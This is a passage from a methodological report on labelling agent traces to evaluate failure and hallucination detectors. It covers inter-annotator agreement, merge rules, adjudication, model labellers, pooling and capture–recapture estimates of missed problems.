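Some of the 36 are probably real false alarms. Badave and colleagues report that the judge often mistook simple repetition for hallucination and sometimes treated an agent's accurate report of a tool failure as an invented fact. The reviewers also compared their findings with the judge's and recorded whether they agreed, so they could notice anything they had missed. Their rejection of a flag is therefore better evidence of a false alarm than the flag's absence from labels made without seeing it. But they were judging a challenge to their own labels, with 8 to 12 minutes for each trace, and no second person checked their decisions.

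Other disagreements may come from different thresholds. The judge's instructions count it as a procedural hallucination if an agent stops early or skips a necessary step. The reviewers' principles say that a failure isn't automatically a hallucination without clear evidence that the agent made something up. An agent that simply gave up halfway could break the judge's rule and satisfy the reviewers'. Such cases could be common, because about 20 of the 36 disputed traces had a procedural label from the judge. (It alone used that label on 26 traces, and in 6 of those the reviewer had found some other hallucination.)

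The published counts don't show which flags were false alarms and which reflected missed labels or differences of definition. If 12 of the 36 unmatched flags were right, precision would be 153/177, or 86%. If the reviewers had wrongly confirmed 14 of the 141 matches, it would be 127/177, or 72%. The kappa of 0.456 that Badave and colleagues report doesn't show which case is correct, since it measures agreement between the judge and the reviewers, not between two people.

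A blind re-reading could narrow this down. New readers could review all 36 disputed traces, all 12 that only the reviewers flagged, all 35 that neither side flagged, and a random 36 of the 141 matches. They would not see the judge's assessment, and they would apply one written rule to agents that stop early. At 8 to 12 minutes per trace, each reader would need 16 to 24 hours.

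## How are second labelling and adjudication done?

Second labelling improves the gold labels before any detector runs, whereas a blind re-reading corrects the score of one detector and has to be repeated for the next. A second person labels the same traces without seeing the first person's work, and someone then settles the differences, which is called adjudication. Benchmarks differ in how many traces are labelled twice and how disputes are handled, and these choices can change a detector's measured precision by tens of points.

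### From definitions to released labels

The work starts with written definitions. In the rainfall example, one labeller might mark only step 3, where the agent makes up the March figure, while another might also mark step 4, where the agent adds that figure to the total. Both are reading carefully, but they need a written rule on whether a consequence of an earlier problem counts as a separate problem.

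Published definitions of the step that caused a failure conflict. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 10, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through at step 12. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would label step 12, because the run could still have recovered until then. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) labels the earliest step that introduces a decisive error which no later step repairs, so it would label step 10. A detector that names step 10 would be scored as correct only on the second benchmark.

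The definitions also have to cover doubtful cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) told annotators to mark a step as an error only if they could cite explicit evidence, such as a broken instruction or a contradicted observation. A reason like "the agent seems off-track" didn't count. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) told annotators to mark an ambiguous step, such as a partly correct patch, as incorrect and to note the ambiguity. The first rule produces a shorter gold list, which tends to lower a detector's measured precision, while the second produces a longer list, which tends to raise it. The first rule may also exclude problems that only an expert would recognise, such as the statistical mistake in the drug trial, if nothing else in the trace contradicts the faulty step.

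The labellers then test the definitions in a calibration round, where they all label the same small set of traces, compare results and rewrite whatever proved unclear. For LongRCA Bench, 22 graduate students calibrated on 100 traces. This changed how they navigated the traces and recorded evidence, but not the definition of a root cause. Traces from this round shouldn't count towards the agreement figures, because the labellers have already discussed them.

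In the main round, each person works alone, without seeing other people's labels or any detector's flags, and writes a short reason for each label that cites specific steps. Varying the pairs helps, because two people with the same habits will agree more often than two people with different ones.

The evaluators should calculate agreement at this point, before the labellers discuss their labels. If the discussion continues until everyone agrees, the final agreement will always be perfect. Chen and colleagues, for example, report that all their final labels were unanimous, but their first-round figures are more informative.

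Either a third person adjudicates the dispute or the labellers discuss it. Discussion can bring up evidence that one of them overlooked, but one labeller may also prevail because of their seniority or confidence. An adjudicator should be free to accept both labels, reject both or say that the trace is inconclusive. Recording the reason for each decision lets others check it. It also shows when many disputes come from the same unclear definition, in which case the earlier labels need to be rechecked. Agreed labels can be wrong, so the adjudicator should also review a sample of those.

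The benchmark's makers should release each person's labels along with the merged ones. Other researchers can then apply a different merge rule, or check whether a detector's score depends on whose labels it is compared with.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people, A and B, read traces with 200 steps in total and mark every step that contains a problem.

| | B marks the step | B doesn't mark it |
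|---|---|---|
| A marks the step | 20 | 15 |
| A doesn't mark it | 10 | 155 |

They agree on 175 of the 200 steps, or 87.5%. But most steps have no mark from either person, and two people who placed their marks at random would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each person marked the same number of steps as before but chose them at random. A marks 35 steps (17.5%) and B marks 30 (15%), so

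pₑ = 0.175 × 0.15 + 0.825 × 0.85 = 0.7275

κ = (0.875 − 0.7275) / (1 − 0.7275) = 0.54

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much correcting for chance agreement matters. Pairs of annotators judged whether agents operating a desktop computer had completed their tasks. They agreed on 97.7% of one agent's runs and 98.6% of another's, but kappa was higher for the first agent (0.88) than for the second (0.86). These figures imply chance agreement of about 81% for the first agent and 90% for the second, so chance could account for more of the agreement on the second agent's runs.

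For failure detectors, agreement on positives is often easier to interpret. It leaves out the steps that neither person marked:

2 × 20 / (35 + 30) = 0.62

This is also the F1 that B would get if scored as a detector against A's labels, with a precision of 20/30 (67%) and a recall of 20/35 (57%).

Unlike agreement on positives, kappa depends on the number of steps that neither person marked. If the traces contained another 400 such steps, kappa would rise to 0.59, although A and B would be no better at agreeing on problems. When labellers write open-ended lists, the number of unmarked items isn't fixed. Someone has to divide the trace into units before kappa can be calculated, and smaller units mean more unmarked ones that count as agreement.

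Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa, which compares two labellers, to any fixed number of labels per item. Different people can label different items. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of labellers that agree. If two of three people mark a step and the third doesn't, one of the three pairs agrees, so the step scores 1/3. The average of these shares over all items replaces pₒ, and the chance term is calculated from everyone's pooled labels.

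Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement Dₑ expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Alpha still works when some items have three labels and others have two. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. If two people name steps 12 and 13 as the cause of a failure, they have nearly agreed, whereas steps 12 and 80 suggest different accounts of what happened. An alpha based on distance treats the second disagreement as worse, while one based only on whether the labels are identical treats both the same. For A and B, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and an identity-based alpha are all 0.54.

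None of these figures can show that a gold list is complete, because a step that both people overlooked counts as agreement. Suppose A and B both mark the same 20 formatting errors and nothing else, while another 20 steps contain false claims. Kappa is then 1, but a detector that flags exactly these 40 problems has a measured precision of 50%. Estimating how many problems both people missed requires other methods.

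A low kappa doesn't show that labels are missing either. Some of the 25 steps that only A or only B marked may be real problems that the other person overlooked, and some may be sound steps marked by mistake. Both lower kappa, but only the real problems belong on the gold list.

### How the merge rule moves precision

A merge rule turns the two sets of marks into one gold list. Unanimity keeps the 20 steps that both people marked, and union keeps all 45 that either marked. Adjudication keeps the 20 plus any of the 25 disputed steps that the adjudicator upholds. A majority rule needs at least three labellers, because two labellers who disagree are always tied.

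Suppose a detector flags 40 of the 200 steps. Both labellers had marked 18 of these, only one had marked 16, and neither had marked 6. The adjudicator upholds the mark on 11 of the 16 disputed steps that the detector flagged, and on 4 of the 9 it didn't flag.

| Merge rule | Steps on the gold list | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 20 | 18 | 45% | 90% |
| Adjudication | 35 | 29 | 72.5% | 83% |
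| Union | 45 | 34 | 85% | 76% |

The detector's output is the same in all three rows, but its precision nearly doubles from unanimity to union. Its recall falls because the longer list includes more steps that it missed. If the adjudicator had ruled only on the 16 disputed steps that the detector flagged and dropped the other 9, precision would still be 72.5%, but the bias of discrepant analysis would raise recall to 29/31, or 94%.

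The choice of rule can also change which detector has the higher precision. A more cautious detector might flag 20 steps, of which both labellers had marked 12, only one had marked 2 and neither had marked 6. Its precision would be 60% under unanimity, 15 points higher than the first detector's, and 70% under union, 15 points lower.

Each rule fails differently as more people label. Suppose 30 of the 200 steps contain real problems. Each of three people has a 60% chance of noticing any given problem and wrongly marks 2% of the sound steps. If their errors are independent, the expected results are as follows.

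| Merge rule | Real problems kept (of 30) | Sound steps wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 6.5 | Almost none |
| Majority | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| Union | 28.1 | 10.0 |

A detector that flagged exactly the 30 real problems would have a measured precision of about 22% under unanimity, 65% under a majority rule and 94% under union. Adding labellers shortens the unanimity list, so paying for more labelling can make that list less complete. The union list includes most of the problems missing from the unanimity list, but more than a quarter of its entries are wrong. Some real problems are much easier to notice than others, so the differences between the rules would be smaller in practice than in this example.

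Union therefore works best as a list of candidates for an adjudicator. If adjudication isn't feasible, publishing a detector's precision under both unanimity and union at least shows how much the figure depends on the disputed steps. The true precision could fall outside that range, since the six flags that neither person marked could be right and some of the agreed labels could be wrong.

### What benchmarks do in practice

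The protocols behind recent sets of labelled traces vary widely, and so do the agreement figures that they publish.

| Source | Second labelling | Reported agreement | How disputes end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, pilot study | Three people on each of 50 traces | Fleiss' kappa 0.538 on whether a step is an error | Disputed steps count as sound |
| Qi and colleagues, benchmark | Three people on each trace, all shown three models' suggestions | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 on customer-service traces, 0.67 on coding traces | Two of three must choose the same step |
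| Chen and colleagues, TraceElephant | Three people, with an unclear amount of overlap | Alpha 0.72 on the responsible agent, 0.64 on the step | Discussion until all agree |
| Hu and colleagues, CUA-Recovery | Second person on 30% of traces from three of six agents | Cohen's kappa 0.77 to 0.88, on pass or fail only | Third person decides |
| Li and colleagues, CodeTracer | Second person on a random 15% | Cohen's kappa 0.73 on the critical step | Not stated |
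| Zhang and colleagues, LongRCA Bench | 294 of 1,041 traces labelled more than once | Same step in 40.3% of pairs | Two experts decide |

**TRAJDEBUG.** In the pilot study, three computer science students inspected every step of 50 failed traces. A step counted as an error only if all three marked it and gave evidence. Qi and colleagues chose this rule so that subjective judgements wouldn't inflate the count. It left 381 errors among 1,373 steps. If the published kappa of 0.538 covers all 1,373 steps and the marks alone decided which steps counted as errors, then roughly 450 to 475 steps were marked by only one or two students, which would be more than the number of accepted errors.

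Qi and colleagues used these labels to study what happens to errors later in a run, and a cautious list is reasonable for that purpose. If the same list were used as gold labels for a detector, any real problems it flagged among the disputed steps would count as false positives. If half of the about 460 disputed steps contained real problems, a detector that flagged every real problem and nothing else would have a measured precision of 381/611, or 62%.

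They also required unanimity on whether each error was repaired by the agent, persisted, or remained without affecting anything. Kappa was only 0.378 on this question, which means many errors can't have had a unanimous answer. Yet the three published totals add up to all 331 errors in the analysis, and the paper doesn't explain how the errors without a unanimous answer were classified.

The benchmark in the same paper has one labelled critical step per failed run. It contains 400 traces from simulated airline and retail customer service and 86 from coding tasks. Three annotators originally labelled each of 110 coding traces, and Qi and colleagues dropped the 24 on which no two annotators chose the same step. They calculated agreement only on the remaining 86, where 66.7% of pairs of annotators agreed. Including the 24 dropped traces would lower the figure to 52%. The 66.7% also implies that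 all three annotators chose the same step in only about half of the retained traces, or about 43 of the original 110.

Dropping disputed traces is defensible when a benchmark needs one right answer, but it makes the remaining task easier than real debugging. Benchmark builders should still calculate agreement on the full set, because otherwise they could reach any kappa they liked by discarding more traces.

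The annotators also weren't fully independent of each other, because each saw the answers of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 before choosing a step. These suggestions were meant to help people understand long traces, but a shared suggestion can lead three people to choose the same wrong step. To check for anchoring, Qi and colleagues compared each model's suggestions with the final labels. Agreement ranged from 31.4% to 76.8%, and they note that no single model consistently determined the labels. That rules out simple copying from one model, but measuring how often people followed whichever suggestion sounded best would require a sample of traces labelled without suggestions.

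**TraceElephant.** Chen and colleagues had three people experienced in debugging multi-agent systems label 220 failed traces. They published alpha from the first round, before any discussion. Agreement was higher on which agent was responsible than on which step, as expected, since there are many more steps than agents to choose from. Chen and colleagues say they distributed the traces evenly among the annotators, but alpha requires at least two labels on some traces, so it isn't clear how many traces alpha covers.

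In the second round, the annotators discussed every trace that any of them had marked as uncertain. This focuses effort on the hard cases, but it depends on people knowing when they might be wrong. The label author in the rainfall example wouldn't have marked step 7 as uncertain, because the closing claim looked routine. A third round, in which each person reviewed some of the others' labels, could catch such cases, although the reviewer could see the existing label.

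For CUA-Recovery, Hu and colleagues had ten graduate students label failed runs of six agents. A second person independently labelled 30% of the traces from three of those agents, and a third person settled disagreements. The double-labelled sample leaves out the three strongest agents, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, whose mistakes could well be harder to locate.

The published agreement, a kappa of 0.88, covers only whether a run passed. But the benchmark depends heavily on the label for the root-cause step, because it hands each failed run to an agent between 0 and 25 steps after that step and tests whether the agent notices the error. If the label is ten steps late, a test meant to begin right after the mistake begins ten steps later. People can agree almost perfectly that a run failed and still disagree about where it went wrong, so the kappa is weak evidence of agreement on the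 root-cause step.

**CodeTracer.** Li and colleagues labelled their benchmark themselves, using the reference solutions and running the code when they needed to settle doubtful cases. One person labelled all the runs on a given task, 15 in most cases. This saves time and makes it easier to compare how different agents approached the task, but if that person misunderstands the task, the same mistake can appear in 15 sets of labels. The random 15% of traces with second labels amounts to hundreds, enough for a fairly precise kappa. The other 85% were each labelled by only one person. The kappa of 0.73 also applies only to the critical step, whereas the benchmark calculates precision from a longer list of incorrect steps.

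**LongRCA Bench** (Zhang and colleagues) reports the weakest agreement in the table, but its figures are perhaps the most useful. Its traces average 156 steps. Two people labelling the same trace chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and came within five steps of each other only 50.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the two steps were more than 20 apart. Most disagreements were therefore about what had caused the failure, so accepting near misses can't resolve them.

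Two experts reviewed the disagreements against the original tasks and traces. A final check covered all 1,200 traces, disputed or not, and removed 60. In the main round, 747 of the 1,041 traces had only one submission. If labellers would have disagreed on these as often as on the others, a different labeller would have chosen another step in more than half of them. The final check probably corrected some of those labels, but reviewers who see an answer with a plausible reason are less likely to arrive at a different one.

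Zhang and colleagues then tested whether their ranking of detection methods depended on whose labels they used. On the 294 traces with several labels, they drew one existing human label per trace, rescored the methods and repeated this 10,000 times. Their own method came first every time. It already had a large lead, finding the exact step in 24.1% of all traces compared with 13.2% for the runner-up, so the ranking of methods with closer scores might still depend on the labels used. The test also can't detect errors that all the labellers share. But it takes little work once the individual labels exist, and researchers could run it for precision on any benchmark that keeps them.

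### Which traces to label twice

Labelling 200 traces once takes 100 hours if each takes half an hour. Labelling 15% of them a second time adds 15 hours, 30% adds 30 hours, and all of them adds 100 hours. Adjudication takes additional time. The smaller samples measure agreement only roughly. If two people choose the same step about two-thirds of the time, the 95% interval is about 17 points either way with 30 double-labelled traces and about 7 with 200.

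Labelling a random sample a second time shows how unreliable the labels are but leaves most of them unchanged. To improve the labels on a limited budget, evaluators can send the second person the traces whose labels are most likely to change. Good candidates include long traces, traces the first labeller was unsure about, and traces where the first labeller recorded one serious problem early and nothing afterwards, since satisfaction of search would do most harm there. If a trace requires specialist knowledge, such as statistics, the second person should have it.

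Evaluators can also look at places that several unrelated detectors flagged, as Martian did for CodeReviewBench. This is efficient, but it only finds problems that detectors can find, so it should be one source of candidates among several.

Researchers at Stanford University use a related idea to find faulty questions in ordinary benchmarks. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so models with higher overall scores should be more likely to answer any given question correctly. If weak models tend to get a question right and strong models tend to get it wrong, the answer key may be wrong, and an expert should check the question. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method flagged had problems.

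The same approach could help with gold labels if many detectors have run on the same traces. If weak detectors match a label and strong ones don't, the label may not describe a real problem. If a flag matches no label and comes mostly from strong detectors, a label may be missing. However, the labels determine which detectors count as strong. If the label author overlooked a whole class of problem, the detectors that find it will look weak, and the method will give their flags less weight. The detectors' results also have to differ. If every detector misses a label, there is no way to tell from the results whether the label is mistaken or the problem is just hard to find.

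A targeted sample overstates how bad the labels are, so it needs to be combined with a random sample. Suppose the first labeller was unsure about 40 of the 200 traces. The second person labels all 40, plus a random 32 of the other 160, and finds a missed problem in 20 of the first group and 8 of the second. Pooling the two groups gives 28 of 72 traces, or 39%. But each of the 32 represents five traces, so the estimate for the whole set is (20 + 8 × 5)/200, or 30%. Checking only the doubtful traces would miss an estimated two-thirds of the affected ones, because the first labeller felt sure about them.

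### Can a language model be the second labeller?

A language model is quicker than a person and doesn't tire, but it costs money. Hu and colleagues estimate that $8,640 of the $16,493 spent on commercial models went on judging runs. Whether a model can replace the second person depends on the question.

A model can come close to human judgement on whether a run passed. Hu and colleagues compared GPT 5.6-Terra with human judges on 80 tasks, counting a task as passed if any of three runs met every requirement. The model and the judges agreed on 75 tasks, with a kappa of 0.818. In all five disagreements, the judges marked the task as passed and the model marked it as failed. As a failure detector, the model flagged 65 tasks, 60 of which the judges had also marked as failed, so its precision was 92% and its recall 100%. Each requirement was written out in advance, which makes this kind of judgement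 much easier than an open-ended search for problems.

Models do worse than human annotators at identifying the step that caused a failure. Qi and colleagues gave three models the full trace, the correct task specification and the details of what had failed. The models' suggestions matched the final label 53% to 77% of the time on customer-service traces, while two human annotators agreed with each other 91% of the time. On coding traces, the models matched the final label 31% to 56% of the time, compared with 67% agreement between human annotators. The comparison probably favours the models, because the annotators had seen the models' suggestions before deciding.

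Models label traces better when they have extra information. When the same three models received only the trace and the fact that it had failed, they named the labelled step in 42% to 53% of the customer-service traces and 10% to 17% of the coding traces. The prompts differed too, so not all of the gap comes from the information. A model labeller should still get the reference solution and the failed tests, even if the detector doesn't.

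The more serious risk is that a model used as a labeller makes the same mistakes as the detector. In the 200-step example, neither person had marked six of the 40 steps the detector flagged. Suppose a model from the same family as the detector joins as a third labeller and marks four of those six. Under the union rule, measured precision rises from 85% to 95%, although nobody has checked whether those four flags are right. Using a model from another developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

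Under unanimity, by contrast, if a model replaces B and finds only half of A's 35 problems, the rule deletes the other half from the gold list, including real problems that the model failed to recognise.

A model is therefore more useful for suggesting problems than for voting on them. It can read every trace without seeing any labels, and a person can then decide on each problem it adds. It shouldn't be able to remove a human label without a person's agreement. The people who decide shouldn't know which problems the model suggested, for the same reasons that apply when they re-read a detector's flags.

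Zhang and colleagues gave a model an even smaller role. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview wrote factual summaries to help annotators navigate long traces, and annotators had to base every label on evidence from the original trace. The summaries did not judge the cause of failure, which avoids suggesting an answer. However, a summary can still leave out the step where things went wrong, and an annotator who relies on it to decide where to look may never read that step.

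Any such arrangement needs a test on traces that two people have labelled independently. For each kind of problem, the evaluators can check whether the model agrees with each person about as well as the two people agree with each other. A model that agrees well on formatting errors may agree poorly on false claims, so a single kappa over all categories could hide poor agreement on the category that matters most.

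## How can the problems nobody labelled be found or estimated?

Even after a second person labels the material, the problems that both people overlooked remain unlabelled. Evaluators can look for these by having people judge the combined findings of several systems. They can also estimate how many remain, either from the overlap between two people's lists or by reading a random sample of the material nobody flagged. Judging more flags mainly corrects the measured precision, while the estimates correct the measured recall.

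### Pooling

The search engine evaluations described earlier, which treat unjudged documents as irrelevant, rely on a shortcut called pooling. For each query, the organisers merge the top results of many systems into one pool, and people judge every document in it. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling in 1975, and the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made it standard practice.

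Evaluators could pool the findings of several failure detectors by running them on the same traces, merging duplicate flags and adding the problems the label author found. People would then judge every item on the list without knowing its source. This is fairer than re-reading only one detector's flags that matched no label, because every detector in the pool gets the same treatment.

Pooling leaves out any problem that every contributor misses, which makes everyone's recall look too high. A detector outside the pool is also penalized for any problem that it alone finds, because the problem counts as a false alarm.

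Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined both effects in TREC's results. An evaluator can estimate how much an outside system's score would suffer by taking a contributing system, deleting the relevant documents that only it supplied, and scoring it again as if it had never taken part. Zobel concluded that comparisons between systems seem reliable but that recall is overestimated, because the pools probably missed many relevant documents. ANCE's late gains in the Covid-19 collection suggest that the comparisons may not be reliable for a new kind of system.

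### From 391 issues to 1,505

AACR-Bench shows how much pooling can add to a gold list. Zhang and colleagues took 200 pull requests from 50 open-source projects in ten programming languages. A language model extracted 391 confirmed issues from the human reviewers' discussions. Six language models then reviewed the same changes, using both an in-house review system and the coding agent Claude Code. About 80 software engineers checked 2,145 of the models' comments. Two engineers judged each comment independently, and a team of six settled disagreements. This added 1,114 issues to the list, an increase of 285%.

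The engineers therefore accepted about half of the comments. Some of the increase comes from defining a problem broadly, since 626 of the final 1,505 issues concern maintainability or readability. One accepted comment is about a function that has an empty body and no note explaining why.

The models and the human reviewers found mostly different issues. Only 31 of the 391 issues found by humans were also found by a model. The models found 1,145 issues, of which 1,027 were each found by only one model. Only 11 were found by three models, so a rule like CodeReviewBench's, which kept only concerns shared by three families of tools, would have discarded about 99% of the models' issues.

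All five models that Zhang and colleagues scored had supplied comments for the list, so the results can't show how well a tool that hadn't contributed would do. Among the five, a model that supplied more of the list also has an advantage if it tends to raise similar issues again.

The published counts give a rough estimate of how many valid findings could be marked wrong for a model left out of the pool. The six models made 1,274 valid findings, counting each issue once for every model that found it. That is about 212 per model, of which about 171 on average came from no other model. If the benchmark had left out an average model, nearly all of those 171 issues would be missing from the list, and about four-fifths of the model's valid findings would count as false alarms.

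The penalty may be smaller for a tool that makes many comments. In one test, GPT-5.2 matched about 709 of the 1,505 issues, so it had probably rediscovered many that other models had supplied. Zhang and colleagues could settle the question with Zobel's approach by removing the issues that only one model supplied, scoring that model again, and repeating this for each of the five models.

Even with this advantage, the models scored poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested each model in four setups, and 19 of the 20 precision figures were between 5.1% and 15.3%. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 39.9% as an agent.

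One likely reason is that the engineers hadn't checked the comments being scored. The models reviewed the code again for the test, and some wrote far more comments than before. In the setup without extra code for context, GPT-5.2 had a recall of 47.1% and a precision of 7.0%, which implies about 10,100 comments. That is almost five times as many as the engineers had checked for all six models together. Most of GPT-5.2's comments counted as wrong although nobody had judged them. In TREC, by contrast, people judge the top results that the contributing systems submitted.

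GPT-5.2's true precision would be 26% if 20% of its roughly 9,400 unmatched comments were valid, and 9% if 2% were. Judging a random sample of a few hundred unmatched comments would be enough to distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a complete list remains a "formidable challenge".

### Estimating the total from two lists

Pooling can't reveal how many problems all the contributors missed, but capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to gauge the size of animal populations, can help estimate that number. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch a second group and see how many have marks. If few do, the population must be much larger than the first catch. Software engineers have applied the method to defects since the 1970s by treating one tester's findings as the marked animals.

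Suppose the label author finds n₁ problems, a second labeller finds n₂, and m problems are on both lists. The true number, N, is unknown. If the second labeller is as likely to find a problem that the label author found as one that the label author missed, the author's share of the second list should be close to the author's share of all problems:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

which gives

N = n₁n₂ / m

If the label author finds 80 problems, the second labeller finds 70 and they have 56 in common, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total, N, is 80 × 70 / 56 = 100. Together they found 80 + 70 − 56 = 94, so they both missed an estimated 6.

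El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same result from a table of who found what. The label author alone found 24 problems, the second labeller alone found 14, and both found 56. If their findings are independent, the number that both missed is 24 × 14 / 56 = 6. A variant by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds 1 to each labeller's total (80 and 70) and to the 56 they share, then subtracts 1 from the result. It estimates 99.9 problems in all. It also works when the lists have nothing in common, where the original formula would divide by zero.

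A standard formula for the sampling error gives a range of about 94 to 106 for the total. That range accounts only for chance, and the independence assumption is a much bigger worry.

Estimating the total number of problems from the overlap between two labellers gives too low a figure when some problems are hard for both to find. Suppose the traces contain 120 problems, of which 60 are obvious and 60 are subtle. Each labeller has a 90% chance of finding any obvious problem and a 30% chance of finding any subtle one. On average, each finds 72 problems and they share 54, so the estimated total is 72 × 72 / 54 = 96. Together they have found 90 and missed 30, but the estimate puts the number missed at only 6.

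The estimate is too low because the overlap consists mostly of obvious problems. When most of what one person finds is also on the other's list, the list looks nearly complete, although both people may simply have found the easy part. For two equally good labellers, the estimate comes out at roughly

N / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the problems' chances of being found, divided by their mean. In this example the chances average 0.6 and have a standard deviation of 0.3, so c is 0.5 and the estimate is 20% too low. Problems that nobody has any chance of noticing, such as a statistical mistake when neither labeller knows statistics, leave no trace in the counts at all.

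A detector can't act as the second labeller for estimating its own recall. If it finds d real problems, and m of them are among the n₁ problems the label author listed, the estimated total is n₁d/m. Dividing d by that total gives m/n₁, which is the recall already measured against the labels.

### What software inspections show about its accuracy

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with known defects. Professionals at a NASA centre had inspected the documents separately. Briand and colleagues grouped these inspectors into every possible team of two, three and so on, and compared each team's estimate with the known number of defects.

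The median estimates were generally too low. No version gave satisfactory results with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, even the best was more than 27% off. With four or more, versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors between 5% and 16%. The true errors may have been larger, because the known defects in the NASA documents were those that developers had noticed during later work, and they may have overlooked some.

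El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors under 48 conditions, each with 30 defects. The median Lincoln–Petersen estimate was only 3% too low when both inspectors were good and all the defects were easy to find, but 30% too low when ten of the defects were hard to find. With those ten hard defects, the two inspectors together found about 20 defects on average and the median estimate was 21, which suggests that one defect remained when about ten did.

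Other research also found estimates that were too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, people looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in a document. Sorting the mistakes by how many people had found them improved the estimate. Another possible remedy is to raise new estimates according to how far estimates fell short in past inspections. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried this and found theoretical limitations, which the data confirmed.

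Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator, in a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest form is the number of distinct problems found plus (k − 1)/k of those that only one of the k labellers found. The two lists of 80 and 70 problems contain 94 distinct problems, 38 of them on only one list, so the jackknife estimate is 94 + 38/2 = 113, compared with 100 from Lincoln–Petersen. Two labellers' lists can't show which estimate is closer to the true number. Four people could label a subset instead. If each person spent half an hour per trace, 30 traces would take 60 hours in total.

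An estimate that is too low can still be useful. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of an organisation that inspects a document again unless the inspectors found at least 57% of its defects. If they found 20 of 30 defects and the method estimates a total of 24, the organisation will still correctly decide not to inspect the document again. If the method suggests that a third of the problems are missing from a gold list, the list probably needs more work, but a figure of 6% doesn't show that the list is nearly complete, because the true figure may be higher.

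The estimate can also be too high. Applying the formula to AACR-Bench, with 391 issues from human reviewers, 1,145 from models and 31 from both, gives a total of about 14,400, or 72 per pull request, which is hard to believe. Human reviewers and models seem to notice different things, so their lists overlap less than independent lists would. Some real overlaps may also have been missed, because the model that looked for duplicates compared only comments on the same block of changed code.

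Missing even a few matches between the lists raises the estimate. If the person comparing the lists of 80 and 70 problems failed to recognise 8 of the 56 that appear on both, the estimate would rise from 100 to 117. Labels that describe no real problem also raise it, because the other labeller is unlikely to have made the same mistake. If 10 of the label author's 80 problems were false and none of them was on the second list, the estimate should be 70 × 70 / 56, or about 88, rather than 100. Evaluators therefore need to adjudicate both lists before they use the formula.

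### Reading what nobody flagged

A random sample avoids the independence assumption. The evaluators divide the traces into segments, such as single steps, and exclude those with a label or a flag. People then closely read a random sample of the rest, with the full trace available.

Suppose 2,000 segments have neither a label nor a flag. Readers check 200 of them and find problems in 3. That is 1.5%, which gives an estimate of 30 problems in all 2,000, assuming no segment contains more than one. With only 3 problems found, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, or 6 to 86 problems.

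Finding no problems in a sample wouldn't prove that the remaining material has none. If n sampled segments contain no problems, the upper 95% confidence limit for the problem rate is approximately 3/n. After 200 clean segments the limit is 1.5%, so if 2,000 segments remain, they could still contain about 30 problems.

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many problems the readers find, not how many segments they read. For rare problems, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√k times the estimate, where k is the number of problems found. Readers therefore need to find about 15 problems for a margin of 50%, and about 61 for a margin of 25%. The table shows how much reading this takes in a very large set of traces, at five minutes per segment.

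| Segments with a problem | Reading for a 50% margin | Reading for a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 150 segments, 13 hours | 610 segments, 51 hours |
| 1 in 67 (1.5%) | 1,000 segments, 85 hours | 4,100 segments, 340 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 segments, 1,300 hours | 61,000 segments, 5,100 hours |

A smaller set needs a smaller sample, because each segment read leaves one fewer to estimate. With 2,000 segments and a rate of 1.5%, reading about 670 would give a margin of error of 50% of that rate, but that is still a third of the material. Adeniji and colleagues could use a sample of only 30 unflagged calculator faults because quiet replacements were common among them.

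Reading a larger share of the segments that look suspicious helps less than one might expect. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 segments are closing messages, which often contain false claims. If 20 of the 30 missed problems are in closing messages, the best split of 200 readings between these and the other segments lowers the standard error only from about 17 problems to 15. If 28 of the 30 are there, the standard error falls to about 11. The evaluators still have to read some of the other segments, because otherwise they would be assuming that those contain no missed problems.

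This method depends on readers noticing the problems. People miss more targets when the targets are rare, and here only about one segment in 67 has a problem. Evaluators can check how many problems readers miss by mixing in segments with known problems. If readers catch 30 of 40 known problems, they may be missing a quarter of the unknown ones too, which would raise the estimate from 30 to 40. Even that is probably too low, because someone has already found the known problems, so they are likely to be easier to spot than the rest.

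The sample also leaves out segments that have a label or a flag. Satisfaction of search suggests that labellers may overlook a second problem close to the first, so those segments need their own sample.

### Combining the corrections

Suppose the two labellers' 94 problems form the gold list, and a detector returns 60 flags, 42 of which each match a different problem on the list. People judge the other 18 flags without knowing which detector raised them, and accept 6 as new problems. Readers then check 200 of the 2,000 segments without a label or a flag and find 3 problems, as before. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the readers miss nothing and the labelled and flagged segments contain no further problems.

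| Problems counted | Total | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
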